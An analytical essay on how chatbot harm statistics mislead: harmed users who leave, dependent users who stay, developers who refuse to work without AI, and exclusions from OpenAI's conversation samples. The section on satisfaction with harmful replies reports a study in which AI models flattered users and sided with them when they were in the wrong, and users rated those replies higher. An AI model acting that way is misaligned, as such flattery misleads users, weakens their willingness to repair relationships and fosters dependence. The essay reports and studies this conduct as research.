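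*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. Continued use for companionship was associated with lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person statistically accounted for most of that association. But every participant was already a user at the first survey. The researchers measured continued use, time with others and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so lower well-being could have come before the continued use.

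Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, had a better starting point because they recruited adults in general, so they could observe some people before they started using chatbots socially. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people in four countries answered at least one of four surveys, and between 26% and 30% at each survey had recently used a chatbot socially. People who felt emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months after that. With a broader measure of social connection, only the link from loneliness to later chatbot use remained. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore stronger than the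 evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, and confounding by indication is a serious concern for any comparison of companion users with other people.

None of these studies used a new-user cohort, which would recruit people before they first used a companion and follow them from then on. An alternative is to randomize stopping. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and blocked the websites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the fourteen-day group, a small effect, and the difference remained two weeks after the break ended. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

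Because the people who stopped for longer were chosen at random, earlier loneliness cannot easily explain the result. The benefit was no larger for people who had used ChatGPT for more time each day, which gives some reason to doubt that heavy use caused the loneliness linked to it in the OpenAI and MIT experiment. However, 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the result may not apply to AI companions. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude anyone who felt unable to do without it.

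### Harm to people who never use the system

Some people are harmed by AI systems they never chose to use. Parikh and colleagues call this ambient exposure, and they call direct, voluntary use personal exposure. The distinction comes from research on air pollution, which separates the pollution in a city's air from the amount each resident breathes in. When a hospital uses an algorithm to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the staff are its users, so a patient who waits too long because of a bad ranking does not appear in any usage log. Parikh and colleagues point to algorithms trained on past healthcare costs, which have systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were.

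People who rarely use chatbots may still be heavily exposed to AI through other people's use of it. The World Bank, for example, uses AI to estimate poverty in places with little data, and the estimates help determine where aid goes. A household that misses out on aid because of an error in the estimates may never have used an AI system.

Non-users are also a less useful comparison group because AI affects them too. Suppose that 2% of people would suffer some harm in a world without AI, that algorithms affecting everyone raise this to 3%, and that using a chatbot raises it further to 4%. Comparing users with non-users would show a difference of one percentage point, even though AI has raised users' risk by two points and non-users' risk by one.

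To detect the missing part, researchers need to compare places or periods with different ambient exposure. This is hard when a model update reaches people everywhere at once. A triage algorithm is easier to study if hospitals adopt it at different times, because hospital records cover every patient who arrives, including those at hospitals that have not yet adopted it.

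## Harmed users who leave

When harm makes people stop using an AI system, measuring only active users underestimates the harm, just as surveying a factory's current workers misses those who quit because they were sick. The size of the error depends on how fast harmed and unharmed users leave, which can't be determined from a figure for active users alone.

### One rate of harm, three different results

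Suppose 100,000 people start using a chatbot on the same day and nobody joins later. Each month, 1% of the unharmed active users suffer a lasting harm, and then 5% of those still unharmed leave for ordinary reasons. In the first month, 1,000 people are harmed and 4,950 of the other 99,000 leave, so 94,050 unharmed users begin the second month. After twelve months, 47,897 people are unharmed and still active, and 8,757 have been harmed.

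Harmed users leave at a separate monthly rate, starting in the month they are harmed. The table shows the results after twelve months for three values of this rate.

| Harmed users who leave each month | Harmed, still active | Harmed, gone | Harmed share of active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 543 | 8,214 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 6,139 | 2,618 | 11.4% |
| 1% | 8,148 | 609 | 14.5% |

The chatbot is equally dangerous in all three rows and harms the same number of people. An analyst who knows only that 1.1% of active users have been harmed cannot tell whether the product is fairly safe or whether most of the people it harmed have left. Comparing products doesn't help. If a second chatbot harmed people at half the monthly rate, but only 1% of its harmed users left each month, 7.6% of its active users would have been harmed after a year. A regulator who compared the two percentages could conclude that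 the safer chatbot was about seven times as dangerous.

In the middle row, harmed and unharmed users leave at the same rate, but the share of 11.4% is higher than the cumulative incidence of 8.8% because many of the 100,000 left early and so spent less time exposed. The risk for someone who uses the chatbot for all twelve months is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4%, while 8.8% is the share of starters who were harmed during their use. Both figures are correct, but the shares in the other two rows measure neither quantity.

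The trend in the harmed share can also mislead. In the top row, the share reaches 1.1% by the sixth month and then stays level, while the number of people who have been harmed grows from 5,175 to 8,757. A redesign that made harmed users leave sooner would lower the share without making anyone safer. Real services also gain new users, who have had little time to be harmed, so rapid growth can lower the share.

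### OpenAI's weekly figures

The 0.15% figure for suicidal planning comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI also gave weekly shares of users for two other conditions, and the share of all messages that contained signs of each. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the user shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

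| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The two suicide figures measure slightly different things. The user share covers explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the message share also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. A message share gives the most weight to the people who write most, so someone who writes less and less as an illness deepens will count for less in it before dropping out of the user share.

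If the detection is accurate, the weekly share sets a minimum: about 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning in that week, so at least that many have done so at some time. When the numbers are steady, a simple formula links the weekly figure to a yearly total:

**new episodes in a year = users showing signs in a week × 52 ÷ average weeks an episode stays visible**

With 1.2 million users a week, there would be 2.4 million new episodes a year if episodes stayed visible for an average of 26 weeks, and 15.6 million if the average were four weeks. The number of people could be smaller, because one person can have several episodes. An episode stops being visible when the person recovers, stops writing about it, or leaves ChatGPT. If people in crisis leave sooner, the same 0.15% therefore represents more episodes a year.

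Some of this distress would exist without ChatGPT. In 2024, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide, according to a figure cited by Platformer. That figure isn't directly comparable to 0.15% a week, because it covers a full year, one age group and a broader condition. But thoughts that common would appear in users' conversations with any very large service, whether or not the service made them worse.

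OpenAI attached several cautions to its numbers, none of which concerns users who had already left. It called the numbers initial estimates that could change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior changed. Because the conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement matter a great deal, and a system that catches a useful share of them will also flag some harmless ones. OpenAI compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that wrongly flagged one healthy person in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms for every real case. Some users also show more than one type of sign, so adding up the three rows would count them more than once. OpenAI also warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these.

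The same publication also reports test results that users leaving cannot distort. OpenAI ran its models on a fixed set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and graded 91% of the new model's replies as meeting its standards, up from 77% for the previous version. Because these conversations are deliberately harder than ordinary ones, the test can show that a model's replies improved, but not how many people they harm.

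OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence figures. Applying the old 0.15% to the new total gives about 1.35 million people, assuming the share stayed the same while the service grew by 100 million users. Platformer had hoped for new data within a year, to see whether changes to the model had reduced the harms. A lower share could mean that they had, or that more of the people in distress had stopped using the service.

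In October 2026 OpenAI released figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, but not on their health. Teenagers used it for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% chatted for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), adds that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI takes this as a sign that its measures work. Judging that would require knowing how many teenagers stop within any given five minutes without a reminder, and whether those who stopped after a reminder felt better or just opened another app.

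### Why people stop

Surveys mostly find ordinary reasons for avoiding chatbots or using them less. Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults who don't use chatbots why they don't. Among them, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% worried about how their personal information would be used, 45% didn't trust the answers to be accurate, and 29% didn't know how to use a chatbot. These non-users may include people who never tried a chatbot, so their answers are only a rough guide to why people quit.

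TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* reports a survey by the site's parent company in which heavy daily use of chatbots fell by 31% in a year. People mentioned privacy, a preference for human contact and worry about becoming too dependent. If people who notice the first signs of dependency cut down or quit, a larger proportion of the remaining users will be people who didn't notice, and the harmed share of active users may rise.

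Sometimes many people leave a product at once for a reason unrelated to their own experience of it. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by more than 295% in March 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the US government. Former users urged others to switch to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and some who canceled said they might come back.

People who leave one chatbot often keep using others. In Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?*, respondents currently used or had regularly used an average of 4.2 chatbots, and used about 1.8 of them every day. Inflection AI is an AI company and paid respondents a few dollars each, so these averages may not hold for the general public. But even much lower averages would mean that many people who leave a chatbot are still exposed to AI elsewhere.

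A usage log doesn't record why people stop using a chatbot. Suppose four people send their last message on the same Tuesday. One enters a psychiatric hospital, one dies, one loses her account for breaking the rules, and one moves to a rival chatbot. From Wednesday on, the log shows no activity for any of them. The provider can look up the ban in its own enforcement files, although analysts sometimes exclude banned accounts. To learn why the other three left, it would need hospital records, a register of deaths and the rival's log.

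The four cases also affect an estimate differently. The hospital patient may return after a month and look the same as someone who was on vacation. The person who switched may come to harm later, and the evidence will then be in the rival's log, which won't include the earlier conversations. The death may be the most serious harm, yet it lowers the prevalence of suicidal planning among active users if the person had shown signs of it.

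Hospitals can observe some of the harmed users who no longer appear in the logs. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, describes a study at one large medical center in which 61% of "AI psychosis" cases were in patients having their first episode of psychosis. This sample is also selected, because it includes only people who reached care. It doesn't count the chatbot users who stayed well, so the 61% describes the patients and can't be used to estimate the risk to users.

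### Departures in online experiments

Technology companies have known about this problem for years from A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. If one version drives away more people than the other, or different kinds of people, the users who remain in each group are no longer comparable.

Researchers at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once showed some users many more advertisements than others, expecting more revenue at first and less use in the long run. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later comparison of the two groups couldn't isolate the long-term effect, because many users had quickly abandoned Bing over the advertisements, which biased the results toward those who remained. Running an experiment for longer can make such a comparison less reliable. If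 the experimenters recognize people by browser cookies, they may lose track of more than 75% of them, and someone who returns with a new cookie may land in the other group.

A product can even look more popular for a while after it gets worse. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) point out that worse search results make people search more, which raises a search engine's share of queries in the short term but drives users away. A chatbot that gave confusing answers could likewise receive more messages per active user.

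Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, put numbers on the difference between looking only at active users and taking departures into account. They imagined a streaming service that inserts advertisements between videos, and simulated 100 experiments based on the clicks of 41,768 real users. In the first week the advertisements appeared to raise clicks by 0.32 on average. The long-term effect among users who stayed was close to zero, at 0.02. The total value of the users to the company nevertheless fell by 0.70, because the advertisements made people leave sooner. The researchers calculated each group's total value as

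**value = sum over future periods of (clicks per active user × share of users still active)**

and then subtracted one group's total from the other's. The method works for clicks because someone who has left really does click zero times. Harm is different. A person who leaves with a lasting harm still has it, so putting harm into the formula in place of clicks would count every leaver as unharmed. The second factor is still useful for monitoring, though, because a provider can calculate the share of users still active from its log and compare it between versions of a model.

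A test can mislead even if nobody leaves it early, because the people in it are the ones who stayed with the old product. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model of a content recommendation service. New users arrive in every period, and each existing user leaves with probability (1 − q)(1 − e), where q is the quality of the recommendations and e is a personal tendency to stay that the service can't observe. In one simulation, the service starts with 75% of its users in a group that gets good recommendations (q = 0.75) and 25% in a group that gets poor ones (q = 0.25). A new algorithm lowers q to 0.70 for the first group and raises it to 0.44 for the second.

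Average quality immediately rises from 0.625 to about 0.637, so the new algorithm looks better in a short test. But the well-served group gradually shrinks to about 65% of users. Average quality settles at about 0.611, lower than before the change, and the service ends up with 3.5% fewer users. A provider that measures harm in the week after releasing a new chatbot model has a similar problem. The measurement excludes users who left because of the old model, and those who will leave because of the new one haven't done so yet.

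If experimenters know who entered each group, they can check how much departures might matter. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) randomly assigned 840 people to five groups. About 92% of participants finished in three of the groups, but only 85% did in the two "strategy" groups, where many people quit during the briefing. To compare equal shares of each group, the researchers removed ten of the 155 finishers from a comparison group, once taking the highest scores and once the lowest. The estimated effect of 0.23 stayed positive in both cases, with limits of 0.05 and 0.43, known as Lee bounds.

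Lee bounds assume, as *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) states, that being in one group instead of the other may cause some people to stay or some to leave, but not both. A harmful chatbot may well violate this assumption by driving some users away while keeping others through dependency. The bounds also apply only to people who would have stayed in either group, which excludes those the product drives away. The study's main analysis made the stronger assumption that the conversation had no effect on people who quit, and used their scores from before it. In a study of harm, this would count leavers as unharmed.

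An analyst who makes no assumption about the users who leave learns very little about how many users were harmed. In the top row of the 100,000-user example, 51,560 people have left by the end of the year. The cumulative incidence is 0.5% if none of them were harmed and 52.1% if all of them were. The true value of 8.8% lies in this range, but nothing in the log can narrow the range.

The problem is smaller when departures have few possible causes. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used 826 automated accounts to study how algorithms treat people of different ages, genders and locations. A ban or suspension could remove an account partway through, so the researchers tested whether some kinds of account stayed active longer than others, and found no evidence that they did. Accounts with the same persona and treatment were designed to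 behave identically, so losing one before the study began couldn't bias the result. Human users, unlike these accounts, differ in ways that affect both how long they stay and how vulnerable they are.

### How much a departure reveals

Most people who stop using a chatbot were probably not harmed by it. They lost interest, found a better product or objected to something the company did. Even in the top row of the example, where harmed users leave ten times as fast as others, 84% of the leavers are unharmed. If the harm were a hundred times rarer, fewer than one leaver in 500 would have suffered it. A monitor that treated a rise in departures as a warning would have raised a false alarm in March 2026, when more users left ChatGPT in reaction to a government contract.

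But users who leave can still account for most of the harm. In the same top row, 94% of the people harmed had left. Leaving is therefore a poor way to tell who was harmed, and an estimate that ignores users who left can miss nearly all of the people harmed.

A provider could find out which row it is closest to, at least for harms that show up in conversations. It could check how many users who showed signs of distress in one week were still active a month later, compared with similar users who showed none. If the distressed users left much faster, the weekly prevalence would miss many more cases than it appears to. This comparison needs only the log, but it can't distinguish people who left because they got worse from those who left because the crisis had passed.

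Surveying leavers directly would help with that. Among 1,000 randomly chosen leavers in the example, about 159 would be harmed in the top row, 57 in the middle row and 14 in the bottom row. A modest survey could detect these differences. With enough detail about who left, analysts could also use weighting, one of the g-methods, which counts some people more heavily to represent similar people who are missing. The survey's main weakness is its response rate, because someone who left in distress may not want to answer a message from the company that runs the chatbot. The survey also cannot reach anyone who has died.

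## Dependent users who stay

Dependency is reliance on an AI system that makes stopping difficult for the user or leaves them worse off if they stop. Dependent users therefore keep using the system and stay exposed, whereas illness makes factory workers quit, which ends their exposure. In a causal diagram, arrows run from use to dependency and from dependency to more use. The result resembles the bottom row of the 100,000-user example, where harmed users rarely left and their share of active users was too high.

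Dependency isn't always bad for the user. A programmer who works twice as fast with AI would lose a lot by giving it up, but may be no worse off for using it. Dependency harms people when they keep using a system that no longer helps them much, or when they lose an ability they still need.

The evidence that use leads to dependency is better than the evidence that dependency leads to more use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a version that was more or less "relationship-seeking". The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed feelings and tried to form a bond. In the first session, participants rated these versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point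 scale, than versions that avoided a bond. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. But participants' sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over the month while their sense of being understood declined. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

Participants came to like the chatbot less but grew more attached to it. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Because the researchers fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, they couldn't see whether attached participants would have talked to it more, but those participants expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future.

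A similar loop may exist in work and study. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each time people hand a task to AI, doing the next one alone feels harder by comparison, so they hand that over too. The paper's experiments lasted about fifteen minutes, which is too short to test this.

### Length-biased sampling

Even if most patients admitted to a hospital go home after one night, a visitor to the wards will see mainly long-stay patients. This is called length-biased sampling, and it happens because a snapshot is more likely to include long stays than short ones. A list of a chatbot's active users is also a snapshot, so it overrepresents long-term users.

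Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot every month. Of these, 950 use it for four months and 50 become dependent and use it for 40 months. Ordinary users open it one day in five, and dependent users open it every day. Once the numbers have settled, the provider's log looks like this:

| | Ordinary users | Dependent users | Dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in a given month | 950 | 50 | 5% |
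| In the middle of a spell of use at a given moment | 3,800 | 2,000 | 34% |
| Open the chatbot on a given day | 760 | 2,000 | 72% |
| Use it at some point in a given year | 15,200 | 2,600 | 15% |

The second row follows from a simple formula:

**share in a snapshot = share of starters × average stay of dependent users ÷ average stay of all starters**

Here that is 5% × 40 ÷ 5.8, or 34%. This figure is correct as a prevalence, since about a third of current users are dependent. But taking it as the risk to a new user would overestimate that risk about sevenfold.

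The daily figure is higher still because dependent users also open the chatbot more often. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, illustrate this effect of frequent use with a website that has 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. On a typical day about 150 people visit, and two-thirds of them are heavy users. In their model, doubling the length of an experiment only halves this bias. A longer window also reduces length bias, but slowly. In the chatbot example, even a full year of data gives a dependent share three times too high. Grouping people by the month they started and following each group would give the correct share, 5%.

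Length bias also distorts comparisons between harms. Suppose that another 50 people a month find the chatbot's replies so disturbing that they quit within a week. This harm affects as many new people each month as dependency does, but at any moment the log contains about 12 people who have suffered it and 2,000 who are dependent. A provider that ranked its problems by the number of active users affected would put dependency far ahead.

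Anyone who judged the chatbot by its retention figures would count the dependent users as successes. In the example, everyone who is still using the chatbot after a year is dependent. If a redesign made 100 of every 1,000 new users dependent instead of 50, one-year retention would double from 5% to 10%, and the average stay would rise from 5.8 to 7.6 months. Both figures would also rise if the redesign made the chatbot more useful.

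### Satisfaction with harmful replies

Asking users what they think of a chatbot may not reveal the problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement or flattery, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 AI models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one test, the models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

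The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the other one, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for being in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to repair the relationship.

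Participants still preferred the replies that had this effect. They rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it about 13% higher. Many described the sycophantic models as objective or fair. A provider judging the two chatbots by user ratings would have chosen the more harmful one.

Cheng and colleagues' evidence on dependence is weaker than their paper's title suggests. They measured trust and the intention to return after a single exchange, and didn't observe whether anyone came back. The comparison replies also disapproved of the participants' behavior, so some of the difference in these measures may reflect a dislike of criticism.

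In ordinary use, if people who dislike flattery stop using an AI system, later ratings will come mostly from people who enjoy it. Some of the worst-affected users may not recognize that anything is wrong. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reduced insight may prevent people from recognizing or reporting their delusions. It also found compulsive use in 13% of 185 accounts of mental harm.

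### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

Researchers can test how people manage without an AI system only if those people agree to give it up. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem while measuring how AI affects programmers' speed. Its first study, using data from February to June 2025, found that experienced developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

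The developers worked on their own open-source projects and submitted more than 800 tasks. They described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. By February 2026 it had these estimates:

| Group | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
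| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point to a speed-up, although both intervals include zero change. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger. In its survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. Other developers declined to join, and one participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

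Withholding the tasks that AI speeds up most lowers the estimate of time saved. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, for an average of 30%. If the developer submits only the first six, the experiment will find a saving of 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer chose the tasks beforehand.

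Besides reliance on AI, METR thinks its pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour made developers less willing to take part. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. For these reasons METR calls its data only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

METR did not test whether developers had lost skill, but its experience suggests that the same kind of refusal would probably obstruct such a test. Suppose that, after a year of using AI, 70 of 100 developers work as fast without it as they used to, while the other 30 take 40% longer. The average slowdown is 12%. If 20 of the 30 refuse to be tested without AI and everyone else agrees, the measured slowdown is only 5%. The bias depends on who refuses. Developers who have kept their skills may also refuse, because working without AI is slow, and if they refused as often as those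 who had lost skill, the estimate would be about right.

Lost skill could also make AI look more useful. METR's design compares developers' speed with AI to their current speed without it. If they now work more slowly without AI, the measured speed-up grows even if they work no faster with AI than before.

### Colonoscopists without AI

Withholding difficult cases is harder when the workplace decides who uses AI and when. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting bowel growths. The system switched on or off automatically according to the date, which made it possible to compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

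The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms barely changed the result.

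In the months after AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% of those without it. AI seems to help when these two rates are compared, but doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in earlier randomized trials may have come from doctors doing worse on the examinations without AI.

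*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects published objections to the study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, there were only 19 doctors, and the study didn't report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. According to the paper, this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

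The last objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is roughly the same proportion as the main result. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they were too rare for the data to rule out a change of nearly half in either direction.

A change in the clinics' workload is a more serious concern. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could happen by chance if those rates had been unusually high. A comparison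 with similar clinics that hadn't adopted AI would have helped separate these explanations, but the study didn't include any.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians' skills had declined.

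A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
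|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right if doctors pay less attention while they are used to having AI but recover after they stop using it.

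The Norwegian result is more convincing for the experienced doctors. The inexperienced ones were still learning, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial counted only doctors who took part in all three phases, so it would have missed anyone who dropped out to avoid working without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls another colonoscopy study "a reassuring signal". But Pedersen and colleagues note that this study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

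### Short experiments on lost skill

Laboratory experiments can remove AI without warning, so participants cannot hold back tasks beforehand. In the first of three experiments by Liu and colleagues, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems either with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then had three more problems to solve alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the other group.

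Part of this gap may have come from selection by the researchers. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone in the AI group who was bad at fractions could pass by asking the AI. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, leaving more weak participants in the AI group.

To address this problem, Liu and colleagues gave the 667 participants in their second experiment a short screening test before anyone had access to AI. The gap was 6 percentage points (71% against 77%), down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points. The effect therefore appears to be real, though for fractions it was probably smaller than the first experiment suggested.

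Other experiments suggest that how people use AI affects how well they later work without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students who practiced mathematics with unrestricted AI later did worse alone than students who had practiced without it. A version of the AI designed to tutor them largely avoided this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed, but they may have been weaker to begin with.

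None of this establishes a lasting loss of skill. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about ten minutes with an AI assistant and don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Their participants were online volunteers who weren't selected for heavy reliance on AI.

### Getting people to stop

When researchers randomly assign periods without AI, people can't choose when to stop, but they can still choose whether to take part, as they could when Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. METR has considered randomly assigning each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or for none. Developers would then withhold fewer individual tasks from the study, but METR expects that more of them would refuse to join.

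Higher pay would persuade some dependent users to stop using an AI system for a study. Researchers could also offer randomly chosen amounts to learn whether people who require more pay have been harmed more. If developers who agree to stop only for $150 an hour turn out to have lost more skill than those who agree for $50, the people who refuse $150 have probably lost more still, though how much would remain a guess. For someone who relies on a companion chatbot to get through a crisis, no payment may be enough, and offering one could be unethical.

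Fixed tasks, which everyone in a study has to attempt, stop participants from withholding the work they least want to do without AI. They also suit a test of skill, because researchers can give the same problems to people with different histories of AI use. But the tasks may not resemble people's real work, which is why METR originally let developers choose their own. And developers who don't want to work without AI can still refuse the whole test.

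The Polish clinics came closest to avoiding refusals, because AI was unavailable on certain days regardless of what the doctors preferred. An employer could do the same with a coding assistant. But the employer would have to agree, and employees who objected strongly enough could leave, just as unwell workers leave a factory. Nobody can impose such a schedule on people who use a companion chatbot at home.

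Any of these studies could record how many people refuse to stop using AI and how much money they turn down. These figures would show how much they would lose by stopping and how many people the estimate of lost skill leaves out. Refusal alone doesn't show harm, since people may refuse simply because AI is useful.

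## Which conversations are sampled

Even people who keep using a chatbot can be missing from the figures, because providers usually study a sample of conversations. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he has stopped sleeping and that his neighbors are spying on him. OpenAI's published usage statistics will exclude his message if he wrote it from his employer's account, turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train on his messages, deletes the conversation or closes his account. Otherwise, the message is included only if it is randomly selected. Software then removes identifying details, separates the message from his account and gives it a label from a fixed list. The closest label is probably "relationships and personal reflection", which the published data merge into a broader category of self-expression.

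### What OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month from July 2024 to December 2025, which OpenAI designed to study how people use ChatGPT, not to monitor harm. The sample excludes messages from users who opted out of sharing them for training, users who gave their age as under 18, and deactivated or banned accounts. It also excludes deleted conversations and all enterprise messages. OpenAI doesn't explain each exclusion there, but privacy rules and contracts are likely reasons for most of them.

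People who opt out may have the most sensitive things to discuss, such as an illness, an abusive partner or a crime. If so, the sample undercounts harms in those conversations. Some people who opt out, though, are probably programmers protecting an employer's code. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says staff may access content to improve models unless the user has opted out. Staff may still access that user's content to provide support or handle legal matters, so OpenAI can sometimes see conversations that it leaves out of its research.

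Deleted conversations probably include many that users regret or want to hide from a partner or parent. A sample that excludes them could miss suicidal thoughts, sexual role-play and delusions that later passed. The privacy reason for excluding them is that the user asked OpenAI to erase the text. ConductAtlas, a website that analyzes company policies, reads OpenAI's privacy policy as setting a 30-day timeline for deletion, with exceptions.

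Many countries give children's data extra legal protection. Leaving out users who say they are minors removes many harms to children from the sample, such as self-harm or an attachment to a chatbot that crowds out friends. Teenagers who claim to be adults remain in the sample, and their problems are counted as adults' problems. The age limit is also close to the ages of some of the heaviest users. Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT* reports that half of the messages in an earlier OpenAI study came from adults under 26.

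Banned accounts are likely to contain the clearest attempts to harm other people, such as fraud or threats. Privacy is a weaker reason to exclude them than to exclude deactivated accounts, though some belong to automated spammers who would distort a study of ordinary use. Deactivated accounts can belong to people who left because of a harm. Closing an account removes the user's earlier messages from the sample, whereas researchers can still sample them if the user only stops writing.

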